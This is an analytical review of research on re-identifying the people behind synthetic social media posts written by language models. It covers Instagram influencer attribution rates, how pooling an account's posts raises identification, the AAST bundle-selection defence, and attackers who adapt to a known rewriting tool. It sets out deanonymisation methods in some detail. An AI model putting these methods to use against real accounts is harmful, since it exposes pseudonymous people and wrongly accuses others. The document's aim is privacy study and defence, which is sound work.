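The attack's success on synthetic posts depended heavily on the classifier. On real blog posts, a support vector machine and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.76. On synthetic blog posts, the support vector machine scored only about 0.4, while the random forest scored above 0.8. A publisher who had tested the release with only the support vector machine might have thought it fairly safe.

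These rates aren't comparable with those of the 2016 experiment, because Jones and his co-authors attributed single posts among five people, whereas the earlier attack used about 99 tweets per account and had 627 candidates. Nobody in either study tested how much an attacker would gain by pooling all of the roughly 85 fluent imitations of a person, but the gain would probably be large.

### What newer models have shown

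No published study appears to have repeated the 2016 Twitter experiment with a modern language model. A repeat would train one model on several hundred people's posts with a user index, release a labelled batch of synthetic posts for each person, sampled at ordinary temperatures, and attack those batches using other posts by the same people. Each of these steps appears in some recent study, but none combines them all.

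In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) come closest on the generating side. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model with downloadable weights, on English and German replies from X. Instead of a user index, the model gets three of a user's earlier replies, each with the post that prompted it, and writes that user's reply to a fourth post. Fine-tuning moved the replies closer to human ones on almost every measure they tried. On a comparison of topic clusters, similarity to real replies rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in English and from 0.80 to 0.97 in German. All these measures compare whole corpora, so they don't show whether a reply written from Anna's history resembles Anna's writing more than Ben's, which an attacker would need to know.

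The nearest counterpart on the attacking side is *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write as any of 30 literary authors on request. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights (an adapter) and leaves the original model unchanged. The requested author serves the same purpose as the user index in the 2016 work. Six attribution classifiers then tried to name the author of each generated passage. With ordinary fine-tuning, they chose the intended author 53% of the time, against a chance rate of 3.3%. The same classifiers averaged about 62% on genuine passages, so the imitations were nearly as easy to attribute as the originals.

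Part of that 53% came from copying. The passages overlapped heavily with the authors' real text, scoring 40 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences. To reduce the copying, Wang, Lau and colleagues first trained a throwaway adapter on plain restatements of the authors' content. They then found the directions in the model's internal activations that this adapter relied on most, and blocked them while training the final one. BLEU fell to 27, but the share of passages assigned to the right author rose slightly, to 57%. In this experiment at least, authors remained identifiable even when the model copied much less of their text, so a publisher who filters copied phrases out of a synthetic corpus may not prevent re-identification.

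Novelists are easier to imitate than most people on social media because they write at length, in voices they have worked on. Chakravorty (2026) reports a much weaker result in *Small Is Enough*, after training adapters on one scientist's published papers to turn machine-edited paragraphs back into that person's style. A classifier gave the output a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's own writing, which is about what it would give a text it couldn't classify. Chakravorty concludes that the adapters mostly removed signs of machine editing and recovered little personal style. This offers little reassurance to source users, because the classifier had learned to separate the scientist's paragraphs from machine paraphrases of them, and the test included no other authors. The rewrites also kept nearly all of the content, which is all a content-based attack would need.

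### Personalising without training

Most people who want a model to write like them paste a few samples into a prompt, and recent research has focused on this method. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five texts by an author and a neutral summary of a sixth, and asked them to write the sixth. For Reddit posts by 100 people, an attribution model ranked the true author in its top five for 26–36% of the imitations, depending on the generator, and for 90% of the genuine posts. For blogs, the figures were 38–44% and 96%. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

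The control condition is at least as relevant to privacy. When the generator was given only the summary and no writing samples, the true author was still in the top five about 19% of the time on Reddit and 16–20% on blogs, three to four times the rate expected by chance. The generator had no examples of the person's style, so this result must have come from the subject matter alone.

In *PersonalBench*, prompted imitations of 50 bloggers were further from any real author than two random bloggers were from each other, because the model's own style dominated. Given an imitation, the LUAR embedding distinguished the imitated blogger's real posts from another blogger's with an AUC of only 0.63. But imitations of different bloggers differed consistently from each other. When only synthetic texts were compared, LUAR detected whether two imitated the same person with an AUC of 0.92.

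An attacker could exploit that second number by prompting the same model to imitate each candidate, then comparing the released account with these imitations instead of the candidates' real posts. Both sets of text would then share the model's own style, so it would no longer interfere with the comparison. The attacker would have to guess which model the publisher used and roughly how the publisher prompted it. *PersonalBench* does not include this attack.

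Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, studied 250 Twitter users. Claude Sonnet 4 read each user's history and paraphrased one of their tweets, and two other models judged whether the paraphrase or the original tweet fitted the user better. They chose the paraphrase 49.7% of the time, but only 13% of the time after the researchers had stripped slang, personal details and cultural references from the histories. Arefin and Hammad infer that the same features that make a text sound like its author make the author identifiable. That is plausible, but the judges only compared two texts and nobody tried to find the user among other users, so neither figure is a re-identification rate.

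An imitation sometimes succeeds because the model copies the user's own sentences. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models to write new product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, giving them three real reviews by each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced reviews that passed as the same author's work 32.5% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 2.5%. Under a simple prompt, 743 of Gemini's sentences exactly matched one in the reviews it had been shown, whereas the reviewers had repeated themselves word for word only 58 times. When a second prompt explicitly told the models not to copy, Gemini's count fell only to 690. Anyone who found such a sentence in a synthetic corpus could identify its author with a search engine, without any analysis of style.

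## Posts written by prompted language models

Tari and Iamnitchi tested how well an attacker could identify authors from a synthetic corpus that someone might publish, which the imitation experiments do not show. They gave three language models 1,216 real Instagram posts by Dutch influencers, asked for synthetic versions in two ways, and then tried to name the influencer behind each synthetic post. They also measured how closely each of the six synthetic sets resembled the real posts, to find out whether a publisher must accept less realistic posts to protect the influencers' identities.

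### The posts and the prompts

The posts come from a collection that Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues built for *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024), a study of hidden advertising. Since July 2022, Dutch video makers have had to register with the country's media authority if they have more than 500,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok, publish at least 24 videos a year, earn money from them and have a registered business. Gui and colleagues used the public register to find 132 influencers whose Instagram accounts they could collect. The posts go back to 2011.

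Tari and Iamnitchi worked with about 116,000 of these posts. About half are in Dutch, and the median post has only 14 words.

The generators were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. All three were released in 2024 or early 2025, and nobody has repeated the experiment with newer models.

The example prompt asked for new posts modelled on a few real ones. The persona prompt told the model that it was one of ten famous twentieth-century writers, such as George Orwell or Samuel Beckett, and asked it to rewrite the posts in that writer's voice without changing their meaning.

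The idea for the persona prompt comes from k-anonymity, a rule for releasing tables of personal data. A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. If many influencers' posts all sound like Orwell, their style should no longer distinguish them. But this is only an analogy, because a prompt doesn't guarantee that at least k people's posts will sound alike.

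Tari and Iamnitchi treat the persona prompt as an upper bound on what a change of style can achieve, reasoning that if sounding like Orwell doesn't stop attribution, milder changes are unlikely to. That is reasonable for style, but it does not cover edits to content, because the prompt tells the model to keep the meaning. Replacing a brand's name with "a skincare company" would barely change the style and might protect the author better.

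### Training the attacker on the influencers' other posts

The attacker is a classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that processes text but does not generate it. Tari and Iamnitchi set aside the 1,216 source posts, trained the classifier on 80% of each influencer's remaining posts, roughly 92,000 in all, and kept the other 20% for testing. The classifier's task was to identify which of the 132 influencers wrote a post. In practice, the attacker would be an organisation that has collected much of a platform's content and wants to know who is in a small, sensitive release.

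The classifier identified the right influencer for 81% of the real test posts. Its macro-F1, which gives every influencer equal weight, was only 0.58 because it did badly on many of the less prolific influencers. This is unsurprising, since one influencer has thousands of training posts and another has about a dozen. Among the 33 most prolific influencers, accuracy was 90% and macro-F1 was 0.88.

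Simpler classifiers did worse on the full list. One that used the words and word pairs in a post, giving most weight to those that few posts share, was right 58% of the time. One that used stylistic measures, such as word length, punctuation and emoji density, was right 32% of the time. Vocabulary partly reflects style, since it includes a person's favourite expressions, but the gap suggests that these people's subjects, and the accounts and brands they tag, identify them better than their punctuation does.

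The 81% probably slightly overstates the attacker's success, as the rates for shuffled tweets did, because posts from the same advertising campaign can fall on both sides of the split.

### Six attribution rates

The table lists the six synthetic sets from most to least attributable. Hashtags, mentions of other accounts, emojis and words are averages per post. Shared topics are topics that also appeared in the real posts. The last column gives the share of synthetic posts with the same sentiment label (positive, neutral or negative) as their paired real post.

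| Set | Posts attributed | Hashtags | Mentions | Emojis | Words | Shared topics | Same sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 81% | 2.89 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 35 | – | – |
| Gemini, examples | 29.7% | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 20 | 17 | 66% |
| Gemini, persona | 22.8% | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 35 | 10 | 43% |
| GPT-4o, persona | 22.2% | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 29 | 9 | 66% |
| DeepSeek, examples | 21.4% | 1.38 | 0.42 | 1.19 | 17 | 5 | 63% |
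| GPT-4o, examples | 21.0% | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1.08 | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| DeepSeek, persona | 16.5% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 25 | 5 | 48% |

The attacker traced between 201 and 361 of the 1,216 posts in each set. Tari and Iamnitchi say the rate fell from 81% to roughly 25%, but the six rates average 22%. These rates are for single posts, so an attacker who could group the posts by account would do better.

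The attack did 22 to 39 times better than a uniform guess (0.8%), but only three to six times better than always naming the most prolific influencer (about 5%). The 5% is the rate for the full collection. It is only an estimate for the synthetic sets, where the rate depends on how many of the 1,216 source posts came from that account.

Tari and Iamnitchi report accuracy but not macro-F1 for the synthetic sets, so it is unclear whether the attacker correctly attributed some of every influencer's posts or mostly those of a few very active influencers.

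The 81% and the synthetic rates also come from different groups of posts. The 81% comes from the held-out fifth of the influencers' other posts, while the synthetic rates come from versions of the 1,216. If the 1,216 include a larger share of posts by the less active influencers, the attacker would have scored below 81% on the real versions too, and rewriting would explain only part of the drop. Running the classifier on the 1,216 real posts would show whether this is the case.

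Small differences between the sets mean little, because with 1,216 posts each rate is uncertain by two to three percentage points in either direction, and by more if attribution tends to succeed or fail together for posts by the same person. GPT-4o's persona posts were 1.2 points more attributable than its example posts, a difference of about 15 posts. This is too small to count as a measurable effect, though Tari and Iamnitchi call it slightly worse. The persona prompt made posts less attributable by 6.9 points with Gemini and 4.9 points with DeepSeek, which are large enough differences to be real.

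### How closely the posts resembled the originals

All six sets contained fewer hashtags and mentions than the real posts. Gemini with the example prompt kept about two-thirds of the hashtags, and DeepSeek with the persona prompt kept a quarter. Posts written with the example prompt used emojis at close to the real rate, while the persona prompt removed most of them. The persona posts were closer to the real posts in length. Gemini's averaged 35 words, the same as the real posts, while example-prompted posts averaged 17 to 22.

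These figures depend on the run as well as the model. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (Tari, Šereiva and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same example prompt and the same group of influencers as the later study. GPT-4o wrote 3.10 emojis per Instagram post, 60% more than the 1.94 in real posts. In the later study, it wrote 15% more than in real posts.

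Tari and Iamnitchi's percentages imply that a sentiment classifier labelled 725 of the source posts positive, 368 neutral and 123 negative. The example prompt made posts more positive. GPT-4o's versions kept 90% of the positive labels but only 18% of the negative ones. The persona prompt had the opposite effect on Gemini, whose versions kept 80% of the negative labels and 41% of the positive ones.

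Overall agreement between source and synthetic labels ranged from 43% to 66%. Making every post positive would have scored 60%, which the four best sets barely beat and the other two fell below. The pairing is also loose for the example prompt, which asks for new posts in the style of several examples rather than a version of each one. For studying mood with such a corpus, low agreement is a bigger problem than missing hashtags.

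Tari and Iamnitchi compared topics by clustering posts by subject and counting a real and a synthetic cluster as shared if they were similar enough. Gemini reproduced the most topics. The persona prompt reduced the number of shared topics from 17 to 10 for Gemini and from 14 to 9 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek shared five topics with the real data under both prompts, but the persona prompt increased its number of topics absent from the real data from two to ten. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that topics "remained largely stable across models."

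The abstract also lists embedding similarity among the fidelity measures, but the paper gives no similarity score between real and synthetic posts. Instead, it groups the posts' embeddings into 50 clusters and plots the cluster centres on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE. Synthetic and real posts appear in different regions of the map, but t-SNE distorts distances, and Tari and Iamnitchi acknowledge that the embedding space is not a direct measure of fidelity.

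They also used the embeddings to check whether posts written in the same literary voice had moved closer together. The posts had done so for nine of the ten writers with DeepSeek, eight with Gemini, and five with GPT-4o, the number expected by chance. They suggest that this may be why the persona prompt failed to protect GPT-4o's posts. That explanation fits the results, but the effect is small. Averaged over the ten writers, DeepSeek's clusters within a voice were about 10% closer together than its clusters overall, and Gemini's about 7%. Closeness within a voice also isn't quite the right measure of privacy, which requires posts by different influencers to become hard to tell apart. Posts can all move towards Orwell's style while still differing in subject matter.

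### Whether realism costs privacy

Tari and Iamnitchi conclude that higher fidelity coincides with greater leakage. Gemini's example posts support this conclusion, since they had the most hashtags, the most shared topics and the highest attribution rate. DeepSeek's persona posts had the fewest hashtags and the lowest attribution rate.

The pattern mostly disappears between these two extremes. GPT-4o's example posts kept more hashtags and emojis than its persona posts and shared 14 topics with the real data rather than 9, but they were no easier to attribute. GPT-4o's example posts were also no easier to attribute than DeepSeek's, which shared only 5 topics.

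Correlations calculated from the table show the same pattern. A correlation of 1 would mean that fidelity and attribution rise in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation with the attribution rate is 0.86 for hashtags, but it falls to 0.60 without Gemini's example posts. For shared topics it falls from 0.78 to 0.47, and for mentions it is about zero. The sets closest to the real length were, if anything, slightly less attributable. With only six points and half a dozen measures, one strong correlation could easily occur by chance.

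The six points also differ in too many ways at once. Each combines a model with a prompt, and models differ in traits such as how readily they copy. A proper test would use one model, change one thing in steps (say, the share of hashtags the model may keep), generate several sets at each step and attack all of them.

The trade-off between fidelity and privacy may not be simple, because most of these fidelity measures describe the corpus as a whole, while identification depends on which details stay with which person. If a publisher shuffled all the hashtags among the posts at random, the average number of hashtags would still match the real data exactly, but a fitness coach's posts would carry a gamer's tags and mislead the attacker. That kind of fidelity doesn't reduce privacy. Fidelity and privacy necessarily conflict only when researchers need each synthetic account to resemble its own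 source, as in the 2016 Twitter experiment.

Wang and colleagues normally gave the generator five random posts by an author. When they instead chose five on the same subject as the post to be written, the output matched the subject better but was harder to attribute. The share of imitations with the true author among the top five of 100 fell from 35% to 17% on Reddit and from 44% to 22% on blogs. They suspect that a narrow set of examples shows the model less of a person's range. Choosing examples by subject would be worth trying on a synthetic corpus.

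### Why a change of voice did not hide the authors

About one post in five was still traced to the right influencer after a language model rewrote it in the style of a novelist such as Hemingway. The most likely reason is that rewriting keeps the subject matter. A post that advertises protein powder still does so after the rewrite, and few of the 132 candidates advertise protein powder.

Results on news articles fit this. When Wang and colleagues gave generators only a summary of an article, the classifier still ranked the true author in its top five, out of 50 journalists, 84–88% of the time, compared with 95% for genuine articles and 10% by chance. Reporters cover beats, and a summary reveals the beat. Influencers also have usual topics, such as make-up, gaming or fitness, but a 14-word caption reveals much less about its author's topic than a news story does.

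In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) held the content of tweets constant and varied only the style. They gave GPT-4o one person's tweets and asked it to rewrite them in the style of other British Twitter users, with samples of each target's own tweets in the prompt. They then used six verification methods to test whether the target had written the result. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, and rejected imitated tweets more firmly than imitated emails or text messages. Elaborate prompts with planning and voting stages worked no better than a one-sentence instruction.

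GPT-4o's posts also had a more varied vocabulary than the posts of the people it imitated, so they had too little of the repetition that is part of a person's style.

Together with the influencer results, this suggests that mostly content survives prompting. Some style may survive too, since a verifier may reject an imitation for sounding like a machine even though it still leans towards its target, as those in *PersonalBench* did.

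Sometimes the content of synthetic posts nearly identifies the source user. Tari and colleagues listed the largest topics in their synthetic influencer posts, and one of GPT-4o's had the top terms "ice", "wimhofmethod" and "cold". The Wim Hof Method is a programme of breathing exercises and cold baths named after the Dutchman who developed it, so a reader could guess the likely source user, or at least a very short list of candidates, without a classifier.

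Copying may explain why the posts Gemini wrote from examples were the easiest to attribute. Wang and colleagues also found Gemini 2.0 Flash more attributable than GPT-4o when both imitated the same people. Gupta and Ishihara counted hundreds of sentences that the later Gemini 3 Pro had copied from its examples, but only two or three under each prompt for GPT 5.2. This evidence is only suggestive because the two Gemini models are different. Tari and Iamnitchi report no check for copied text. Searching for phrases shared by the synthetic posts and their sources would show how much of the 29.7% came from copying.

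### Reasons the rates may be too low or too high

The classifier was trained only on human writing but tested on machine writing. Some of its errors must come from that mismatch rather than from a loss of identifying information. An attacker could remove much of the mismatch by training on machine imitations of each candidate's writing, an attack suggested by the *PersonalBench* results. This would be easy here because Tari and Iamnitchi publish their prompts and anyone can use the models. Nobody has tried it on the influencer posts, but it would probably raise the identification rates.

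The choice of RoBERTa-large may also have weakened the attack. Tari and Iamnitchi call their attacker multilingual, but RoBERTa-large was pretrained on English text, and about half the posts are Dutch. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of Dutch posts partly makes up for this, but a model already pretrained on Dutch might do better. The attacker also had to name someone for every post, even the doubtful ones.

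Other features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Every author was on the list of candidates, so the classifier never had to handle a post by anyone else. It had a lot of labelled writing for most candidates. The candidates were professional influencers, who stick to a recognisable subject, tag other accounts and repeat their own hashtags more than a person who complains about work under a pseudonym does.

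Explicit sales talk explains only a little of it. Gui and colleagues found the wording of affiliate marketing, in which the influencer earns a commission on each sale, in under 3% of the English Instagram posts and 0.5% of the Dutch ones. Those figures leave out ordinary paid endorsements and the brands and friends whom influencers tag without being paid. Real posts mention 0.74 other accounts on average.

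Tari and Iamnitchi acknowledge that short Instagram posts may not represent longer writing on Reddit or Facebook. They tested only attribution attacks, which used the text without the timestamps, images and reply networks that a real release might include. They also did not compare the persona prompt with established protections such as differential privacy.

Ma and colleagues replaced handles, links and hashtags in tweets with placeholders before generating synthetic versions. Doing the same to the influencers' posts and repeating the attack would be a simple way to measure how much of the 22% depends on tags. If most of it does, a publisher could remove most of the risk with a few lines of code, but the corpus would lose the hashtags that many researchers want it for.

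## Many synthetic posts under one account

Tari and Iamnitchi's attacker judged each synthetic post separately and named the right influencer about one time in five. If a release keeps account labels, an attacker can combine evidence from all of an account's posts. Clues too weak to be useful in a single post can then identify most of the accounts.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose an attack scores 250 candidates on how well each one fits a post. The true author scores half a point more than each rival on average, but that lead typically varies by a point in either direction due to chance. On a single post, the author beats a given rival only 69% of the time. About 77 of the 249 rivals therefore score higher, so the author ranks about 78th.

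The attacker now adds up the scores for $n$ posts from the same account. The average lead grows to $0.5n$, but the typical effect of luck grows only to $\sqrt{n}$, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If luck follows a bell curve, the author beats a given rival with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5\,n}{\sqrt{n}}\right)=\Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point $x$ standard deviations above its centre.

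| Posts added up | Average lead | Typical luck | Author beats a given rival | Author's expected place among 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 78th |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 40th |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 98% | 7th |
| 36 | 18 | 6 | 99.9% | 1st |

In this example, 16 equally revealing posts together move the author from the middle of the list into the top eight.

The calculation assumes that chance affects each post independently, which is not true of real posts. Ten posts from one argument about a football match repeat the same clues, so they add less information about the author than ten unrelated posts would.

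### Pooling genuine posts

Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, tested an early author embedding that reads several of a person's posts together. Its accuracy rose with the number of posts. Given the text, hour and community of 16 Reddit posts, it ranked the right person in the top eight of 111,396 candidates 65% of the time. On Twitter, the rate was 18% among 169,663 candidates. The Twitter test was harder because the researchers had as little as 1% of all tweets and matched people's August tweets to their October ones.

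Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, measured how quickly the risk grows with the number of comments per user. They used LUAR, the author-embedding network, to search for each of 100 Reddit users among 68,000 candidates. The right person was in the top eight 2% of the time with one comment per user and 93% of the time with 16. Random guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

They also trained a rewriter, KiP, to hide the author. During training, KiP wrote several rewrites of each comment and was rewarded for those that were far from the original in LUAR's embedding, close to it in meaning, and grammatical. When each of the two best versions of KiP rewrote all 16 comments, LUAR ranked the right person's genuine comments in the top eight only 2% and 4% of the time.

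Putting the comments in lower case and tidying their spacing and punctuation cut LUAR's success rate in this test from 93% to 30%. The candidates' own comments were left unchanged, so an attacker who tidied those too would probably recover much of the loss.

The rewriter was also less effective against a simple verifier that compares character sequences. With two or four comments, the verifier made more errors on text from one version of KiP than on unaltered text. By eight comments, this advantage had disappeared.

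### Choosing texts for the whole bundle

KiP rewrites one text at a time, so it has no step to correct a habit that shows up only across sixteen texts. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation (AAST), which chooses the synthetic texts for an account together.

For each source text, AAST uses a summarising model to write ten summaries and picks one that keeps the meaning and sentiment. A language model then writes four new texts from that summary, without seeing the original, under instructions to keep the meaning and vary the style. Ma and colleagues tried two models with downloadable weights, Mistral-Small and Microsoft's Phi-4. AAST discards the two new texts whose style is closest to the source text, leaving two for each place in the bundle.

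To choose between them, AAST needs a second bundle by the same user, called the partner bundle. It tries each candidate $c$ in its place, computes a LUAR embedding for the whole bundle, and scores the result:

$$\mathcal{L}(c)=0.6\,s_{\text{partner}}(c)-0.4\,s_{\text{crowd}}(c).$$

Here $s_{\text{partner}}$ is the similarity between the bundle and its partner, and $s_{\text{crowd}}$ is the bundle's average similarity to the eight closest bundles by other users. The candidate with the lower score is selected. This favors candidates that make the user's two bundles less alike while keeping the bundle close to other users' bundles.

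Suppose the bundle with candidate A has a similarity of 0.80 to its partner and 0.70 to the crowd. Its score is 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20. With candidate B, the similarities are 0.74 and 0.72, so the score is 0.444 − 0.288 = 0.156. AAST chooses B, which has the lower score. If two candidates score within 0.002 of each other, AAST chooses the one whose character sequences are less similar to the partner bundle's.

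Two bundles of 16 texts, with two candidates for each text, allow more than four billion combinations. AAST goes through the texts once instead of trying every combination, choosing the best candidate for each text while keeping the others fixed.

### Comparing synthetic bundles with each other

Ma and colleagues tested AAST on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers. They split each person's 32 texts into two bundles of 16 and made a synthetic version of each bundle. The attacker took one synthetic bundle and ranked the 250 users' other synthetic bundles by their similarity to it.

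The attacker in this main test never sees genuine writing. A correct match shows that two synthetic bundles come from the same person, but not who that person is. The match would help an attacker who had already identified the person behind one of the bundles, perhaps because that person appeared in two releases.

The table shows how often LUAR ranked the right user in the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance. JAMDEC is another rewriter. *TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as extracting keywords from a text, generating many variations around them with a small language model, and filtering out those that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. The last two columns show AAST with each of its generators.

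| Corpus and texts per bundle | Real texts | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST, Phi-4 | AAST, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reddit, 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 31.8% | 28.4% |
| Reddit, 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Blogs, 1 | 52.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Blogs, 8 | 98.0% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 21.3% | 40.3% |
| Blogs, 16 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 83.6% | 61.4% | 65.7% |

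With one text per bundle, the attack on AAST did no better than guessing. With 16, it succeeded about 61% of the time on blogs, 19 times the chance rate. Both rows use the same method, so almost all of the measured risk comes from keeping an account's texts together. A publisher who doesn't need account labels would get more protection from deleting them than from any of the rewriters, at least against this attacker.

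AAST beat both rewriters, KiP and JAMDEC, though neither comparison is entirely fair. KiP's output in this experiment contained broken words such as "griev ing" and fragments of its control settings, so it may not have run as its developers intended. JAMDEC often lost the content. In one published example, it dropped a relative's diagnosis, which was the point of the post. On a 100-point measure of how well the meaning was preserved, AAST scored 73 to 76 at 16 texts, about the same as KiP, while JAMDEC scored around 50.

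Ordinary rewriting with a language model gave almost no protection at this scale. RUPTA, a system that anonymises each text separately, left at least 98% of users in the top eight with either generator.

Ma and colleagues attribute most of the privacy gain to bundle selection, which means choosing the whole bundle together. Their figures support this for verification. With 16 texts, the verifier's AUC was 0.90 on real Reddit bundles, 0.86 on synthetic bundles made without bundle selection, and 0.67 on those made with it. For attribution, summarising and rewriting reduced the risk more than bundle selection did. With Phi-4 and no bundle selection, the top-eight rate fell from nearly 100% to 75% on Reddit and 73% on blogs. Bundle selection lowered it by another 12 to 14 points.

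Hiding surface details may matter more than either. When the researchers replaced handles, links, hashtags, numbers, emojis and repeated punctuation with placeholders before generating Reddit texts with Mistral, the top-eight rate at 16 texts fell from 64% to 14%. The meaning score also fell, from 73 to 51, so they left this step out of the main test.

It is unclear whether masking alone would work as well. In the run the paper labels as masking without bundle selection, the rate was still 76%. But that run's meaning score was 72, about the same as the unmasked runs, so masking may have been switched off.

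LUAR is both the attacker in the table and part of AAST, which picks the texts that are hardest for LUAR to match. This could make the defence look better than it is, so Ma and colleagues ran a second attack that only counts sequences of characters and words. At 16 texts, it placed 21% to 30% of AAST's users in the top eight, against 40% to 52% for JAMDEC, 64% to 66% for KiP and about 80% for real texts. The defences ranked in the same order as they did against LUAR. But this older attack was also weaker on real texts, so the result is little evidence of how well AAST would work against a strong attacker other than LUAR. A different modern author embedding might do better than LUAR.

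To use the scoring formula, the publisher must also know which two bundles come from the same person. Publishers rarely know when two pseudonymous accounts have the same owner, and those are the accounts this attack would link.

### Comparing synthetic text with genuine writing

Only one of Ma and colleagues' experiments gives the attacker genuine writing. Its benchmark comes from *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, and contains 100 tweets and 100 articles by each of 500 journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*. The attacker uses the journalists' genuine articles to try to identify who wrote synthetic tweets, or their genuine tweets to try to identify who wrote synthetic articles. AAST has no access to the attacker's texts. Ma and colleagues turned on the masking of handles, links and hashtags for this experiment.

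The attack compares embeddings from a language model instructed to find stylistically similar text. The table gives its top-one accuracy, where chance is 0.2%. The figures for genuine text come from *CROSSNEWS*, which used the same attack but may have sampled the texts differently.

| Text to identify | Attacker holds | Genuine | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Articles | 18.4% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.3–2.2% |
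| Articles | Tweets | 20.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.2–1.9% |

With a second version of the instruction, the lowest rate was 0.9%, so the synthetic rates range from about 1% to 5%, roughly 5 to 25 times chance. AAST's rates are at the lower end. With AAST, the true journalist's average rank was between 173rd and 224th out of 500, compared with about 250th for random guessing. An attacker would learn something about each journalist but could name very few.

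These low rates aren't directly comparable with the 61% on blogs, because the journalist test has twice as many candidates, counts only first guesses, masks identifiers and requires the attacker to match news prose to tweets. The top-eight rate for AAST's synthetic journalism is still only 5% to 8%, but the change of genre alone could explain much of the gap. Nobody has reported how often an attacker can match AAST's synthetic Reddit posts to the same user's genuine Reddit posts, which is what most publishers would want to know.

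*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) does use that design, with a different rewriter. The attacker has other posts by every student and ranks all the students by how likely they are to have written each released rewrite. The rewriter groups students by style and moves each text towards its group's average, much as AAST moves a bundle towards the crowd. The study divides the mean reciprocal rank by its value under guessing, so 1.0 means no better than chance and results from lists of different lengths are easier to compare. On this measure, AAST's blog bundles of 16 texts would score about 17, and the real blogs about 40.

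### Short posts and long accounts

The Reddit and blog texts in the main test are much longer than most social media posts. In one sample the Reddit posts averaged 159 words, so a bundle of 16 held about 2,500 words. Matching that would take about 180 captions of 14 words, the median length in the influencer collection. Re-identification rates for bundles of 16 synthetic tweets should therefore be lower than these.

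But AAST also has less text to rewrite when posts are short. After masking, some of the journalists' tweets consisted of a placeholder and a single word such as "No" or "haha". Four rewrites of "haha" don't differ enough for bundle selection to matter. The synthetic tweets also lost most of their meaning, scoring 15 to 18 out of 100, compared with 28 to 31 for the synthetic articles. Their identification rates are low partly because they contain little that could identify anyone, and they would be of little use to a researcher studying what journalists say on Twitter.

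Many accounts contain far more than 16 posts. On blogs, the top-eight rate for AAST with Phi-4 rose from 21% with 8 texts to 38% with 12 and 61% with 16, without levelling off. Ma and colleagues didn't test longer bundles. If the rate keeps rising as the arithmetic of pooling predicts, a few dozen texts would be enough to match nearly everyone.

### Attackers who copy the defence

All the attackers so far were built for ordinary human writing. Loiseau and colleagues observe that studies of rewriting usually measure privacy by running an attribution classifier of this kind on the altered text. A determined attacker would adapt to the rewriting, and *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) describes two such attackers. The first knows which rewriting tool the author used, runs it on texts by known authors and trains a classifier on the output.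 The second knows only that the tool is one of several, and trains on output from all of them.

AAST is easy to reproduce because its code is public and its generators are free to download. An attacker with genuine posts by 250 suspects could run all the posts through AAST and compare the output with the released corpus. The attacker would then be comparing synthetic text with synthetic text, as with the imitated bloggers in *PersonalBench*.

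LUAR found 2% to 4% of people when Bao and Carpuat matched KiP's rewrites to genuine comments, and 94% to 98% when Ma and colleagues matched KiP's rewrites to each other. Much of that gap comes from the number of candidates, 68,000 in the first study and 250 in the second, and the second study also had longer texts. But some of it probably has the same cause as in *PersonalBench*, where the model's own style hid the synthetic posts' resemblance to genuine ones but not the differences between people.

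Another attacker could ignore style and collect facts. In the published examples, AAST kept a relative's diagnosis, the church the writer had left and the terms of a debt to an employer. Lermen's team built their attack to collect details like these, but none of the attacks on AAST works that way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private topics and events can remain in the output, and leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. They add random noise to one step in some runs but don't claim a formal guarantee for the released texts.

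### Accusing the wrong person

A top-eight rate of 61% also means that the attack names many people who did not write the texts. Searching for all 250 bloggers produces 2,000 names, eight for each, of which about 154 are right and the other 92% are wrong. An investigator who treats a shortlist as a list of suspects would harm far more people than the attack correctly identifies.

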